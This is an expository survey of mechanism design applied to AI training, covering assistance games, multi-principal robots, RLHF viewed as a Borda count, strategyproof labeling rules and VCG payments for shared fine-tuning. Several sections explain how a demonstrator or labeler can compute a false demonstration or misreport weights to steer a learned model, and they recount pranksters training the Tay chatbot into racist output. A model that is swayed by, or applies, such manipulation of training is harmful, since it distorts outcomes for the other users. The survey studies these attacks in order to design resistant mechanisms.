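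A payment restores honesty in this case. If the buyer charges 10 for accepting a decent-looking crate, the seller of a rotten one gains nothing by dyeing it, and the seller of a decent one does as well by leaving it alone. Kephart proved that payments can always restore honesty if adopting a disguise directly never costs more than reaching it through another disguise. When the revelation principle fails, designers can no longer limit their search to honest mechanisms. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best mechanism is then NP-hard, even with two outcomes and people who all have the same utility function.

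A designer can also pay to check what people say. Suppose a dean has one post to give to either history or physics. Each department has a candidate whose value to the university is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The department knows this value, and wants the post whatever it is. A check costs the dean 8 and reveals the candidate's true value. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, proved that the dean should favour one department, say history. If physics claims 40 or less, history gets the post without a check. If physics claims more, the dean checks whichever department made the higher claim, and gives it the post if the claim is true.

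Neither department can gain by lying. When physics claims 40 or less, history gets the post whatever it says. In every other case the dean checks the winner, so an exaggeration that wins the comparison loses the post. The threshold *t\** is the value at which the dean is indifferent between giving history the post unchecked and checking. If *t* is the value of history's candidate and *c* the cost of a check, then

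*E[t] = E[max(t, t\*)] − c.*

With *t\** at 40, both sides equal 50. On average the dean gets 60.8 after paying for checks. She would get 50 by choosing without asking, 58.7 by always checking the higher claim, and 66.7 if she knew the truth.

Real checks are often less reliable. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) models a seller who can sometimes detect when a buyer falsely claims a discount. As the checks improve, the seller's best prices move gradually from what she would charge with no checks to the most each buyer would pay, so even a poor check is of some use.

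All these methods work best for facts, such as a candidate's record, which a dean can examine. No inspector can confirm that Cara prefers 25 degrees, so something else has to deter false reports about preferences. One possible deterrent is the person's own preference.

### One person and one machine

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model now called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, *R(s, a, b; θ)*, where *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the person's action and *b* is the robot's. Only the person knows *θ*, which describes what she wants. The robot starts with a probability for each possible *θ* and revises these probabilities as it watches her.

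Because the two rewards are identical, anything that makes the robot serve the person worse also lowers the person's own reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states formally that, in a version where the person sends a message about her choices, an honest message is always best for her. This result depends on the robot having no other goal. Cara, by contrast, had a reason to exaggerate because her landlord wanted the flat colder than she did.

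The person may still do something other than what she would do alone. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, she makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple 1 − *θ*.

Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will conclude that she much prefers them and make 90, which are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever *θ* lies between 41/92 and 51/92. If she acted alone, she would have reason to do so only when *θ* is exactly 1/2.

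Her choice misrepresents what she would most like to make at that moment, but it gives the robot a better idea of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn designers not to assume that users just do the task as well as they can. They also simulated a robot that learned from someone steering it around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences for each version of the task. The robot behaved better after demonstrations chosen to teach it than after demonstrations that only collected the most reward. A demonstrator who only collected reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid.

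### Several people and one robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending the model to people with competing aims, and Fickinger, Critch and colleagues did so in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). In their main case, several people each demonstrate a task, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of the rewards it has inferred for them. The robot no longer shares any one person's goal, so a person may gain by misleading it.

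Gibbard's 1978 theorem on rules that use chance applies directly to robots that learn from people's demonstrations. A demonstration is a sequence of situations and actions. If there are finitely many of each, there are finitely many demonstrations, and choosing one is in effect casting a vote. The robot's learning procedure turns these votes into a lottery over its behaviour. If people care only about that behaviour and may have any preferences over it, the only procedures that nobody can manipulate are lotteries over rules in which either only one person's vote matters or only two outcomes are possible.

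Fickinger and colleagues also considered the usual ways around the theorem. They didn't want to charge people, and they thought preferences over real tasks would often have several peaks, which rules out using the median. They were left hoping that a successful lie would be too hard to compute.

### Computing a lie

Many robots learn by matching features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as the time spent on each kind of ground. The procedure finds a reward function under which the robot's expected feature totals equal the average of the demonstrators' totals. Someone who knows the other demonstrations can therefore work backwards. If *φ\** stands for the totals she wants from the robot, *φⱼ* for those that person *j* demonstrated, and *N* for the number of people, her own demonstration should have totals of

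*N φ\* − (sum of the others' φⱼ).*

In the flat, this formula gives the answer of 37 that would get Cara her 25 degrees under averaging.

Often no demonstration has exactly the required totals, just as Cara could not answer above 30. Fickinger and colleagues therefore look for the behaviour whose totals are closest, measured by squared distance. The unknowns are the probabilities of being in each situation and taking each action at each step. The rules for how one situation leads to the next put linear constraints on these probabilities, and standard methods solve such problems in polynomial time.

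This gives the best lie only by an approximate measure, because behaviours with similar feature totals can differ in value to the liar. The liar also has to know what the others will demonstrate. Even so, the result undermines the hope that the difficulty of computing a good lie would be enough to protect the robot.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in a first version of the paper, tested a similar program on a simulated 5-by-6 grid with three features and 40 steps. One of two simulated people valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. When the second person valued only the first feature, an honest demonstration was best for the first person. When the second person valued only the third feature, the program found a false demonstration that served the first person better. The first person would therefore need to know the second person's values to decide whether to lie.

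### Making the demonstration matter

The proposed remedy is to learn from actions that people care about for their own sake. Suppose person *i* receives a reward *Rᵢ(τᵢ)* from the demonstration *τᵢ* itself, as well as from whatever the robot does after seeing all the demonstrations. Person *i* then chooses *τᵢ* to maximise

*β Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(robot's behaviour)],*

where *β* is the weight of the demonstration relative to the robot's behaviour. A false demonstration now has a price, because the person has to do something she likes less. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions.

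They state that if rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, honesty is a dominant strategy under every mechanism once *β* exceeds *M*. But they define *M* as a limit on the reward from one step, and the robot may act for many. Suppose five people each choose music for ten hours, and the robot then plays one kind of music for ten hours. It counts each person's first hour as a vote and breaks ties at random. An hour of jazz is worth 2 to Ana, an hour of folk 1 and an hour of rock 0, so *M* is 2. Let *β* be 3.

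When two of the others start with folk and two with rock, Ana leaves folk and rock tied if she honestly starts with jazz, and the robot's music is worth 5 to her on average. If she starts with folk instead, folk wins and the robot's music is worth 10 to her. She loses 3 × 1 in the false first hour but gains 5 from the robot's music, so she lies even though *β* exceeds *M*.

The argument does work when *β* exceeds *T* × *M*, where *T* is the number of steps the robot takes. In this example, *β* would have to exceed 20. With whole-number rewards, demonstrating anything but a favourite loses a person at least *β*, and they can gain at most *T* × *M* from the change in the robot's behaviour. Even then, if Ana liked jazz and folk equally, her best choice would depend on what the others played, but she would still be showing the robot something she liked best.

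In the simulated grid, the person who had gained by lying became honest when *β* rose above about 100, and the total reward from the robot's behaviour increased significantly. This threshold for *β* can't be compared directly with *M* or *T* × *M*, because the program weighs *β* against squared distances between feature totals.

A smaller *β* can still discourage some lies. For example, a plurality vote might have three voters, three options and random tie-breaking, with each voter's values adding up to 1. If the other two voters split between a person's second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to that person on average. Voting for the second choice makes it win. Without a cost of lying, the person gains from lying whenever their second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true of a third of all possible preferences.

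At *β* = 1, a person who tells the lie also loses the difference in value between her first and second choices. Someone who values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would gain about 0.07 in the vote but lose 0.1 on her own action, so she stays honest. Lying can now be beneficial for only a ninth of possible preferences. The people who can still gain are nearly indifferent between their top two options, so they lose little on their own action by lying.

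Repetition can also make people lose more by misreporting. The first version of the paper describes a robot that lets each person choose an action many times, takes their most frequent choice as their vote, and then acts once. Someone has to give up their favourite at least half the time to cast a false vote. Honest voting is the best strategy if each person gets more than 20 turns, no option is worth more than 10 to anyone, and second choices are always worth at least 1 less than favourites.

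### The Tay example

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned to converse from messages on Twitter. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks by sending it extreme messages in very large numbers. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the pranksters knew they were influencing the system and had different goals from its creators and other users. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages would have had consequences for the sender.

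A work account would probably have stopped most of the pranks, but it isn't quite the remedy in their model, where people lose only by acting against their own preferences. At work, people may also suffer for sincere remarks their employer dislikes, so they would hide some true preferences along with the false ones. The remedy also doesn't address the number of messages, which raises the same problem as false names in an auction.

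### What a favourite leaves out

Even an honest action may reveal only what someone likes best. Suppose Ana values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has a combined value of 0.8, and the others 0.6 each. But Ana always chooses the first option and Ben the third, so the robot never learns that the middle one is a good compromise. The first version of the paper proves that with one person who always picks their favourite, a robot can learn to act without any loss. With several people, the loss can grow in proportion to the time the robot acts, however long it watches first.

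The demonstration may also lack high stakes. People usually want an assistant because it will keep working long after they have taught it, so the demonstration is a small part of what they care about. If rewards go up to 10 and the robot takes 1,000 steps, the guarantee requires *β* to be above 10,000.

People with plenty of money or free time can also act out a false preference more easily than people with little of either. Fickinger and colleagues raise this objection to systems in which voters pay to show how much they care, since willingness to pay depends on wealth. The objection also applies to their own remedy when demonstrations require money or time.

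To learn more than people's favourites, they propose a mechanism in which people and the robot act together. It has *M* rounds, where *M* is now the number of options. In each round, every person chooses an option, and the robot carries it out only if that person has not had it before. An option gets 1 point from each person who chooses it in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. After each round, the robot has a small chance of stopping and picking an option at random, set so that it completes all the rounds half the time. If it completes them, it draws the final option with probability proportional to the option's points.

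People prefer to get good things sooner, so they choose their favourite first, then their second choice, and so on until they have revealed their whole ranking. The final lottery also rewards an honest order, for the same reason as the Borda lottery. But in the last round, the only option Ana has left is worth nothing to her. She loses nothing by repeating an earlier choice instead, and this keeps the bad option from getting its last 1/3 of a point. The robot could prevent this by awarding those points itself.

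Fickinger and colleagues measure performance by distortion, the highest possible ratio between the total value of the best option and the expected total value of the mechanism's choice. They prove that distortion grows no faster than √(*M* log *M*), where *M* is the number of options. Choosing at random can have a distortion of *M*, since everyone may want the same option. For 100 options, √(*M* ln *M*) is about 21, but the bound leaves out a constant factor, so 21 is not an estimate of the actual distortion.

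In Ana and Ben's case, if both are honest, the mechanism picks the compromise about 30 per cent of the time and achieves an average total of 0.66. This is better than the 0.6 from following one person's favourite, but slightly worse than choosing at random. People also have to experience most of the options to reveal their rankings, which may be fine for music but not for irreversible decisions.

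### Later work

Both versions of the paper appeared at workshops in 2020, and the experiments used only simulated people. Much of the later work on assistance games has involved only one person. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant in an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier studies had used around ten or fewer. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first provably efficient learning methods for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. Over time, these methods achieve at least about 63 per cent of the best possible joint reward, and guaranteeing a higher share is computationally intractable. In both papers the person and the assistant still share one reward, so neither deals with people who want to mislead the assistant.

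*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) studies the cost of acting out a false preference in another setting, where a regulator infers people's profiles from their behaviour and offers them matching incentives. Someone who imitates another profile may get better offers but has to keep behaving in ways that suit her less. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) treats strategic reporting as the main issue when several parties with different values influence one model. Some of that research concerns language models, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies strategyproofness to labelers' comparisons, where a false comparison has no direct cost.

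## 2023–2026: training one language model on the feedback of people who disagree

The robots in the last section learned from actions that people cared about for their own sake. Developers of language models mostly ask labelers to compare answers instead, and a labeler gives up nothing by choosing the answer she likes less. When labelers disagree about how the model should behave, some may gain by misreporting which answer they prefer.

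### From comparisons to a trained model

In RLHF, a labeler reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer fits a reward model that gives every answer *y* a score *r(y)*. The usual formula for the chance that a labeler picks *y* over *z* is

*exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))].*

If labelers pick one answer over another three times in four, the preferred answer scores about 1.1 higher, because the odds are 3 to 1 and *exp*(1.1) is about 3. The developer then adjusts the language model to give higher-scoring answers. Researchers use the term "policy" for the way the adjusted model answers.

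The formula gives each answer a single score, as if one person had made all the comparisons. When several people made them, the score is a compromise, and a labeler can shift it by favoring one kind of answer more often than she honestly would. Cara did much the same when she answered 30 to raise the average temperature.

### RLHF as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who the labeler is. They proved that standard preference learning then reaches the same compromise as the Borda count, which ranks answers by how often each one beats the alternatives.

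In one of their examples, low-income students are a minority who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, and preference learning gives them too little weight. Suppose that leaving the information out is worth 1 to each of the other students, who make up 80 per cent, and that including it is worth 10 to each low-income student. Including it is better by 1.2 on average. But by the formula above, a student in the majority picks the answer without it 73 per cent of the time, and a low-income student almost never does. So 58 per cent of the labels are for leaving it out, and that answer gets the higher score. Low-income students already pick the answer with the information nearly every time, so they have no way to show that it matters ten times as much to them as leaving it out does to the others.

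An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that developers end up using the Borda count even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine opinions. They also inherit its weakness, which is that a voter can help her favourite by ranking its main rival last. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the Borda result, the speaker likewise concludes that labelers have an incentive to game their answers.

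### A lie that changes the answer

Several later methods estimate each labeler's preferences separately and then combine them. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that labelers can manipulate two of these methods as well. The paper describes each answer by a list of features, *φ*, and each labeler by a list of weights, *θ*. An answer is worth *θ·φ* to a labeler, the sum of each feature times its weight. Each labeler compares a fixed set of pairs of answers and can choose as if she had different weights.

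Suppose the first feature is how practical an answer is and the second is how cautious it is. Ana cares only about practicality, so her weights are (1, 0), and Ben cares only about caution, so his are (0, 1). Answer *a* has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer *b* has (3/4, 0). Ana values *a* at 1/2 and *b* at 3/4, while Ben values *a* at 1/2 and *b* at 0. The total value is 1 for *a* and 3/4 for *b*, so a method that maximises total value picks *a*.

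Ana can do better by labeling as if she disliked caution, with weights (1, −1). Her reported value for *a* then falls to 0, and the total for *a* falls to 1/2. Answer *b* still totals 3/4, so it wins. Ana gets 3/4 instead of 1/2, and Ben gets nothing. Her lie would be hard to spot because labelers' choices are noisy. She would pick *b* over *a* 56 per cent of the time if she were honest and 68 per cent of the time if she lied.

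The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, picks the answer that is best for whoever is worst off. If Ben's weights are (1/2, 1/2), he values *a* at 1/2 and *b* at 3/8, and the method picks *a*. If Ana tells the same lie, *a* seems to be worth nothing to her, so the method picks *b*.

A single liar can do far more damage in a larger group. Suppose ten labelers care only about a first feature and an eleventh cares only about a second, each with a weight of 1. Answer *a* has almost 1 unit of the first feature. Answer *b* has 0.01 units of the second and very slightly more of a third feature than *a* has of the first. Nobody cares about the third feature, so *a* is worth almost 10 to the group and *b* is worth 0.01. But if the eleventh labeler claims a weight of 10 on the third feature, *b* wins. She gains 0.01, and the others together lose almost 10. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that such a lie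 can make the loss almost as large as the model's limits on features and weights allow.

This lie works because the method lets one person claim to care ten times as much as anyone else. A developer could defeat it by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall length, but Ana's lie would still succeed. Her scaled weights would be about (0.71, −0.71), so *b* would total 0.53 and *a* would total 0.50.

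### Why strategyproof methods can do badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that with *k* labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible social welfare.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each option becomes an answer with its own feature, so labelers can rank the answers in any order. Every labeler values her favourite at 1, her second choice at just under 1 and everything else at close to 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that such a rule must either always follow the same labeler or only ever choose between the same two answers.

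Both kinds of rule can fail badly. A method that follows labeler 1 can pick an answer worth about 1 in total when another is worth almost *k*. This can happen when labeler 1's favourite is everyone else's last choice and labeler 1's second choice is everyone else's favourite. If only two answers can ever win, then in some cases all the labelers will value both at almost nothing.

Choosing at random does not help. If every labeler has a different favourite but they all share a second choice, a random dictatorship never picks that second choice and produces a total of about 1 instead of almost *k*. A lottery over pairs of answers would seldom include it if there are many answers.

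If nobody values an answer below zero, the limit cannot be lower. A random dictatorship with equal odds gives each of the *k* labelers at least a 1/*k* chance of getting her favourite. The expected total value is therefore at least 1/*k* of the total if every labeler got her favourite, which no single answer can exceed.

### The Pessimistic Median algorithm

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that the average features a policy can produce fill a box, so that a developer can set each feature anywhere in its range without limiting the others. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then has five steps:

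1. For each labeler, find the weights that best explain her choices. Statisticians call this a maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the set of weights that are also plausible given the amount of data.
3. Take one plausible list of weights from each labeler and find the median weight for each feature. Do this for every possible combination, which gives a set of plausible medians.
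4. Score each policy by the value it would have under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Suppose three labelers have weights of 2, 1 and −1 on how detailed answers are. The average is positive, so a method that used the average would make answers as detailed as possible. If the third labeler claimed −10, the average would turn negative and the method would make answers as short as possible. The median is 1 in both cases, so her exaggeration has no effect on a method that uses the median, just as Cara's had none under the median rule for the heating.

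This works for several features at once because of the box assumption. The best policy sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. Each feature is therefore decided by a majority vote between more and less of it, and no labeler gains by voting for the side she opposes. The algorithm would be strategyproof if it had everyone's exact reported weights.

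In practice it has to estimate them. Suppose a feature can range from −1 to 1 and the data leave it unclear whether the median weight is positive. The algorithm then plays safe and sets the feature to 0. A labeler who mildly wants more detail might tip the balance by exaggerating, so the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the most she can gain by misreporting is

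*C κ √[(d + ln(k/δ)) / n],*

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons she makes and *C* is a constant. The number *κ* is smaller when her comparisons give better evidence about every policy the model might end up with. Evidence about the best policy alone is not enough, because other people's reports could lead to any of them. She cannot change *κ*, since she does not choose the pairs. To halve the limit on her gain, the developer needs about four times as many comparisons from her.

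Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most

*C₁ √[d ln(k/δ) / k] + C₂ k κ\* √[(d + ln(k/δ)) / n],*

where *κ\** depends only on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first part comes from using the median instead of the average, and shrinks as more labelers take part. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of labelers. To keep it from growing when that number doubles, each labeler has to make roughly four times as many comparisons. The same limit applies if labelers exaggerate but keep the right sign on each weight, because that only makes the direction they want clearer.

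The first part of the formula requires the median of the labelers' weights to be close to their average. In the Pell Grant example, the students' median weight on including the information is −1, while their average weight is +1.2. Asking more students would not close this gap, and the algorithm would still leave the information out.

The box assumption is demanding too, because real features limit one another. An answer cannot be both as short and as thorough as possible, for example. The assumption even excludes the example of Ana and Ben, where a policy can only mix *a* and *b*, so it becomes less cautious as it becomes more practical. The paper extends its proofs to tasks with several steps, but it reports no experiments, so it does not show how the algorithm would perform on real labels.

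### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found a different group of strategyproof rules. They also describe people by weights on features, but in their framework the finished model faces a series of queries, each with two possible answers. They summarise everything the model does in one list of numbers, which they call its impact:

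*ψ = E[α (P − 1/2)].*

Here *α* is the difference between the two answers' features, *P* is the probability that the model picks the first answer, and *E* averages over all the queries. The impact *ψ* lists how much of each feature the model adds compared with one that tosses a coin every time, so someone with weights *θ* gains *θ·ψ*.

The impacts that a model can achieve, or come arbitrarily close to, form a region with flat sides and no dents, which the researchers call impact space. Total welfare is a weighted sum of a point's coordinates in this space, so finding the best impact is a standard optimisation problem. Each point inside the region corresponds to one model, ignoring differences that never affect a model's choices.

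One way to decide how the model should answer is to hold a vote on every query. Each person reports their weights, the system uses them to work out which of two answers that person would prefer, and a voting rule sets how often the model gives each answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that this is strategyproof as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes the model less likely to give it. Honesty is optimal because a person's welfare is a sum over queries, and an honest report casts the vote they want on every query.

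Ana's lie no longer works under such a rule. Her honest weights already count as a vote for *b*, and claiming to dislike caution doesn't add to that vote. Ben votes for *a*, so a model that gives answers in proportion to their votes gives each one half the time. Their total is then 7/8 on average, compared with 1 if the model always gave *a*.

If the model always follows vote shares, the result is equivalent to a random dictatorship. Running one literally would require a separate model for each person, but a single model can usually give everyone the same expected welfare, because any mixture of achievable impacts is also achievable. Suppose there is one query and three of four people prefer the first answer. A model that scores that answer 1.1 higher than the other will pick it three times in four, as the random dictatorship would. If all four agreed, a single model could only get very close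 to the random dictatorship, because the formula never produces a probability of exactly 1.

### When ordinary RLHF is strategyproof

Standard RLHF is anonymous because it pools labels without regard to who gave them. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that if the model faces the same mix of queries in use as in training, it gives everyone the same welfare as a system that draws a labeler at random for each query and copies a choice she might make. If labelers also always pick the answer they prefer, anonymous RLHF amounts to a vote on each query and is strategyproof. If each labeler provides the same share of the labels on every query, it is a random dictatorship.

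This result is consistent with the point about gaming the Borda count because the two concern different ways of using the scores. A Borda election always picks the option with the most points, while the model in this proof picks answers with probabilities that reflect how labelers voted. That makes it much like the Borda lottery from the section on voting, which is strategyproof. If a developer makes the model give the higher-scoring answer every time, the lie from the Borda example works again. RLHF that pushes a model hard towards high scores brings it closer to this behavior.

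Noisy labels also give labelers a reason to exaggerate again. Suppose Ana mildly prefers one answer and would honestly pick it 60 per cent of the time. She can make the model more likely to give that answer by picking it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a labeler in this position gains by claiming stronger preferences, however strong her claims already are.

It is debatable whether this is lying, since Ana still picks the answer she prefers. If she would otherwise have picked the wrong one by mistake, her consistency makes the labels more accurate. If she would have wavered because her preference was weak, her consistency hides that. Kleine Buening and colleagues count a labeler as misreporting only if she chooses as if she had different weights, and they do not let her change individual labels afterwards, partly to avoid confusing manipulation with correcting noise. Real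 choices do contain some noise. In a kidney-allocation dataset that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, people who saw the same comparison again answered differently 6.9 per cent of the time.

### What random dictatorship costs

A random dictatorship can do very badly when a few people care a lot and many slightly prefer the opposite. In the Pell Grant example, it would include the information only 20 per cent of the time, so the students would be worse off on average than if the model tossed a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, however the draw is weighted, the group's welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible.

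They then used real choices in four datasets to estimate the loss. In one dataset, 2,387 people compared language model answers, and another has the views of 19 people with a stake in a food charity's decisions. The average majority margin in the table is the gap between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides of a query, averaged over queries.

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
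|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language model answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Charitable food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The losses are limited, as the researchers say, but 42 per cent is still a lot. Part of it may come from errors in the estimated weights, which can look like disagreement. The weights predicted only 60 per cent of people's other choices in the trolley problems. The researchers also treated the original choices as honest, so their figures measure the loss a strategyproof rule would cause, but not whether it would make people more honest.

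Some people in the language model dataset did worse than they would have with a coin toss, whether the model used random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF or the policy with the highest total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest setting a minimum level of welfare for each person, which removes such harm but lowers average welfare. To meet the minimum, the method gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. They do not prove that the method is strategyproof, and people might gain by making themselves look worse off, as Ana did under MaxMin-RLHF.

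### How the two sets of results fit together

The 1/*k* limit and the strategyproof rules for impact space are compatible because they apply to different kinds of choice. The proof of the limit assumes that the model can choose among many answers to one question and that labelers can rank them in any order. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the model only two answers at a time, and a vote between two options can be strategyproof. The Pessimistic Median algorithm uses a similar restriction, since the box assumption turns each feature into a vote between more and less of it. A chatbot chooses from a vast number of possible answers whose features constrain one another, so neither approach fully applies to it.

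Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that their work starts from the weights people report, while the earlier work also deals with errors in estimating weights from labels. Those errors matter with realistic amounts of data. Each person in the language model dataset made about 57 comparisons (*n*), and the researchers described the answers by 15 features (*d*). The factor √(*d*/*n*) in the limit on gains from lying is therefore about 0.5, before multiplying by constants whose values nobody has worked out. Reducing the factor to 0.05 would take 6,000 comparisons from each person.

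The worst cases differ because the proofs treat dislike differently. Random dictatorship guarantees 1/*k* of the best welfare only if nobody values an answer below zero. In impact space, people's gains and losses are relative to a coin toss, so one person's favourite answer can harm others more than it benefits that person.

Both papers assume that the value of an answer is a weighted sum of known features. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this assumption by letting the value of each feature level off or accelerate. Allowing for such changes predicted choices clearly better only for kidney allocation, where ignoring them would have reduced welfare by about 1 per cent. But if the features leave out something people care about, a rule that is strategyproof in theory may still reward lying.

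### Whether labelers really misreport

There seems to be no published evidence that paid labelers have misreported their preferences to steer a language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic, ideological and inattentive labelers as possibilities but gives no measurements. In the closest known case, the people who misled the chatbot Tay were members of the public, not paid labelers.

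There is more reason to think that labels are unreliable for reasons other than strategic misreporting. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite sixty years of behavioural research showing that people answer questions on which they have no real opinion, make up preferences on the spot and understand the same question differently. They argue that these problems are common in judgements about values, which matter most in training. A strategyproof method would not correct any of them.

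Many labelers may also have little to gain from misreporting. Someone who provides one label in every 2,387 can hardly change the model, and may never use it. An organised group could have more influence. So could each of the 19 people consulted about the food charity, who had a direct interest in where the food went.

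## 2024–2026: charging or paying people who shape a trained model

Training methods that reward honesty without payments take little account of how strongly people feel, so a few people with a lot at stake can lose to many who hardly care. Charging people for their influence can solve this, as Clarke's mechanism does for public goods. Since 2024, researchers have designed such charges for language models. Others have studied how to pay labelers, who may be careless as well as dishonest.

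### Several groups sharing one model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider a provider that fine-tunes (further trains) one language model for several groups, such as departments of a company or hospitals with different specialities. The groups share the model and its cost because a separate model for each would be too expensive. Each group reports how many people it has and a reward model that scores every possible answer. In one version, scores can't be negative and each group's highest score must be 1.

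The provider chooses the model that maximises

*w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ − D.*

Here *wᵢ* is the size of group *i*, and *vᵢ* is the average score that the group gives the model's answers. *D* is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the one the provider started with. Developers use such penalties to stop training from spoiling what a model already does well. A common choice is

*D = λ Σ p(x) ln[p(x) / p₀(x)],*

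where the new model gives answer *x* with probability *p(x)*, the starting model gave it with probability *p₀(x)*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a legal department and a marketing department have one person each, *λ* is 0.5, and the starting model gives a cautious answer half the time and a lively one half the time. Legal scores cautious answers at 1 and lively ones at 0.5, and marketing does the reverse. If both report honestly, training leaves the model unchanged, and it is worth 0.75 to each. If legal instead scores lively answers at 0, the model gives cautious answers 73 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.87 to legal.

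Legal cannot score its favourite answer above 1, but it can understate its score for the answer it likes least. Sun and colleagues proved that some lie of this kind benefits a group whatever the other groups report, as long as the group's lowest score is above 0 and it does not like all answers equally. The penalty makes the model respond gradually, so even a small lie shifts it, whereas a small exaggeration usually changes nothing in a vote between two options. When a group's lowest score is already 0, some other lie will usually help, but the group may need to know the other groups' reports to find it. Groups can also gain by overstating their size.

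### What each group pays

Ordinary VCG payments cover only the losses of other participants, and the penalty *D* is nobody's loss. Sun and colleagues therefore treat it as if it were the loss of one more participant, whose preferences everyone knows. Group *i* pays

*pᵢ = Wᵢ(model trained without group i) − Wᵢ(chosen model),*

where *Wᵢ* is the provider's objective without group *i*'s own term. The usual VCG proof then works. In the example, the model would have given lively answers 73 per cent of the time without legal.

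| Legal's report | Value to legal | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Lively answers scored at 0 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

Any other payment that keeps honesty the best strategy can differ from Sun and colleagues' payment only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. Laffont and Green had proved a similar result for public goods, but theorems of this kind require a continuous range of preferences, and group sizes are whole numbers. Sun and colleagues solve this problem by noting that a group that gives every answer the same score has no effect on the model, whatever size it claims. The reported size can therefore change from three to four without a jump in the outcome if the group's scores are made equal before the change and restored afterwards. The result covers penalties under which the model changes smoothly with the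 reports, including the one above.

The payments do not reflect the cost of training, so the provider would find it hard to recover that cost. The provider could add a fixed fee without giving anyone a reason to lie, but the fee would sometimes leave a group worse off than if it had not taken part. The payments also require an objective that is a sum, so they do not work for MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to help whoever is worst off.

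The groups have to trust the provider to calculate the charges correctly. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) proposes VCG-like payments for participants who train a model together without a central server. Each pair can check the payment between them using information they already share.

Measurement errors weaken the guarantee slightly, for example when a provider has to estimate a group's average score from a sample of the model's answers. If the scores the mechanism uses differ from the reported ones by at most *ε*, a group of *w* people can gain at most 2*wε* by misreporting its scores. The factor of 2 arises because the errors can raise the chosen model's measured value to the group by up to *wε* and lower a better model's by the same amount. For ten people and errors of up to 0.02, the group can gain at most 0.4, while the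 model can be worth up to 10 to the group.

### Tests with simulated lies

Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, a language model Meta released in 2023. In one task, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted humorous ones. In another, one group wanted faithful summaries of Reddit posts and the other cared about their general quality. To save computing, the researchers trained one model for each goal, blended the two in various proportions and used the mechanism to choose among the blends. The first group exaggerated either its size or the difference between its preferences and the other group's. Either lie could get the group a model it preferred, but the payment cancelled the gain, and honesty was best in every setting.

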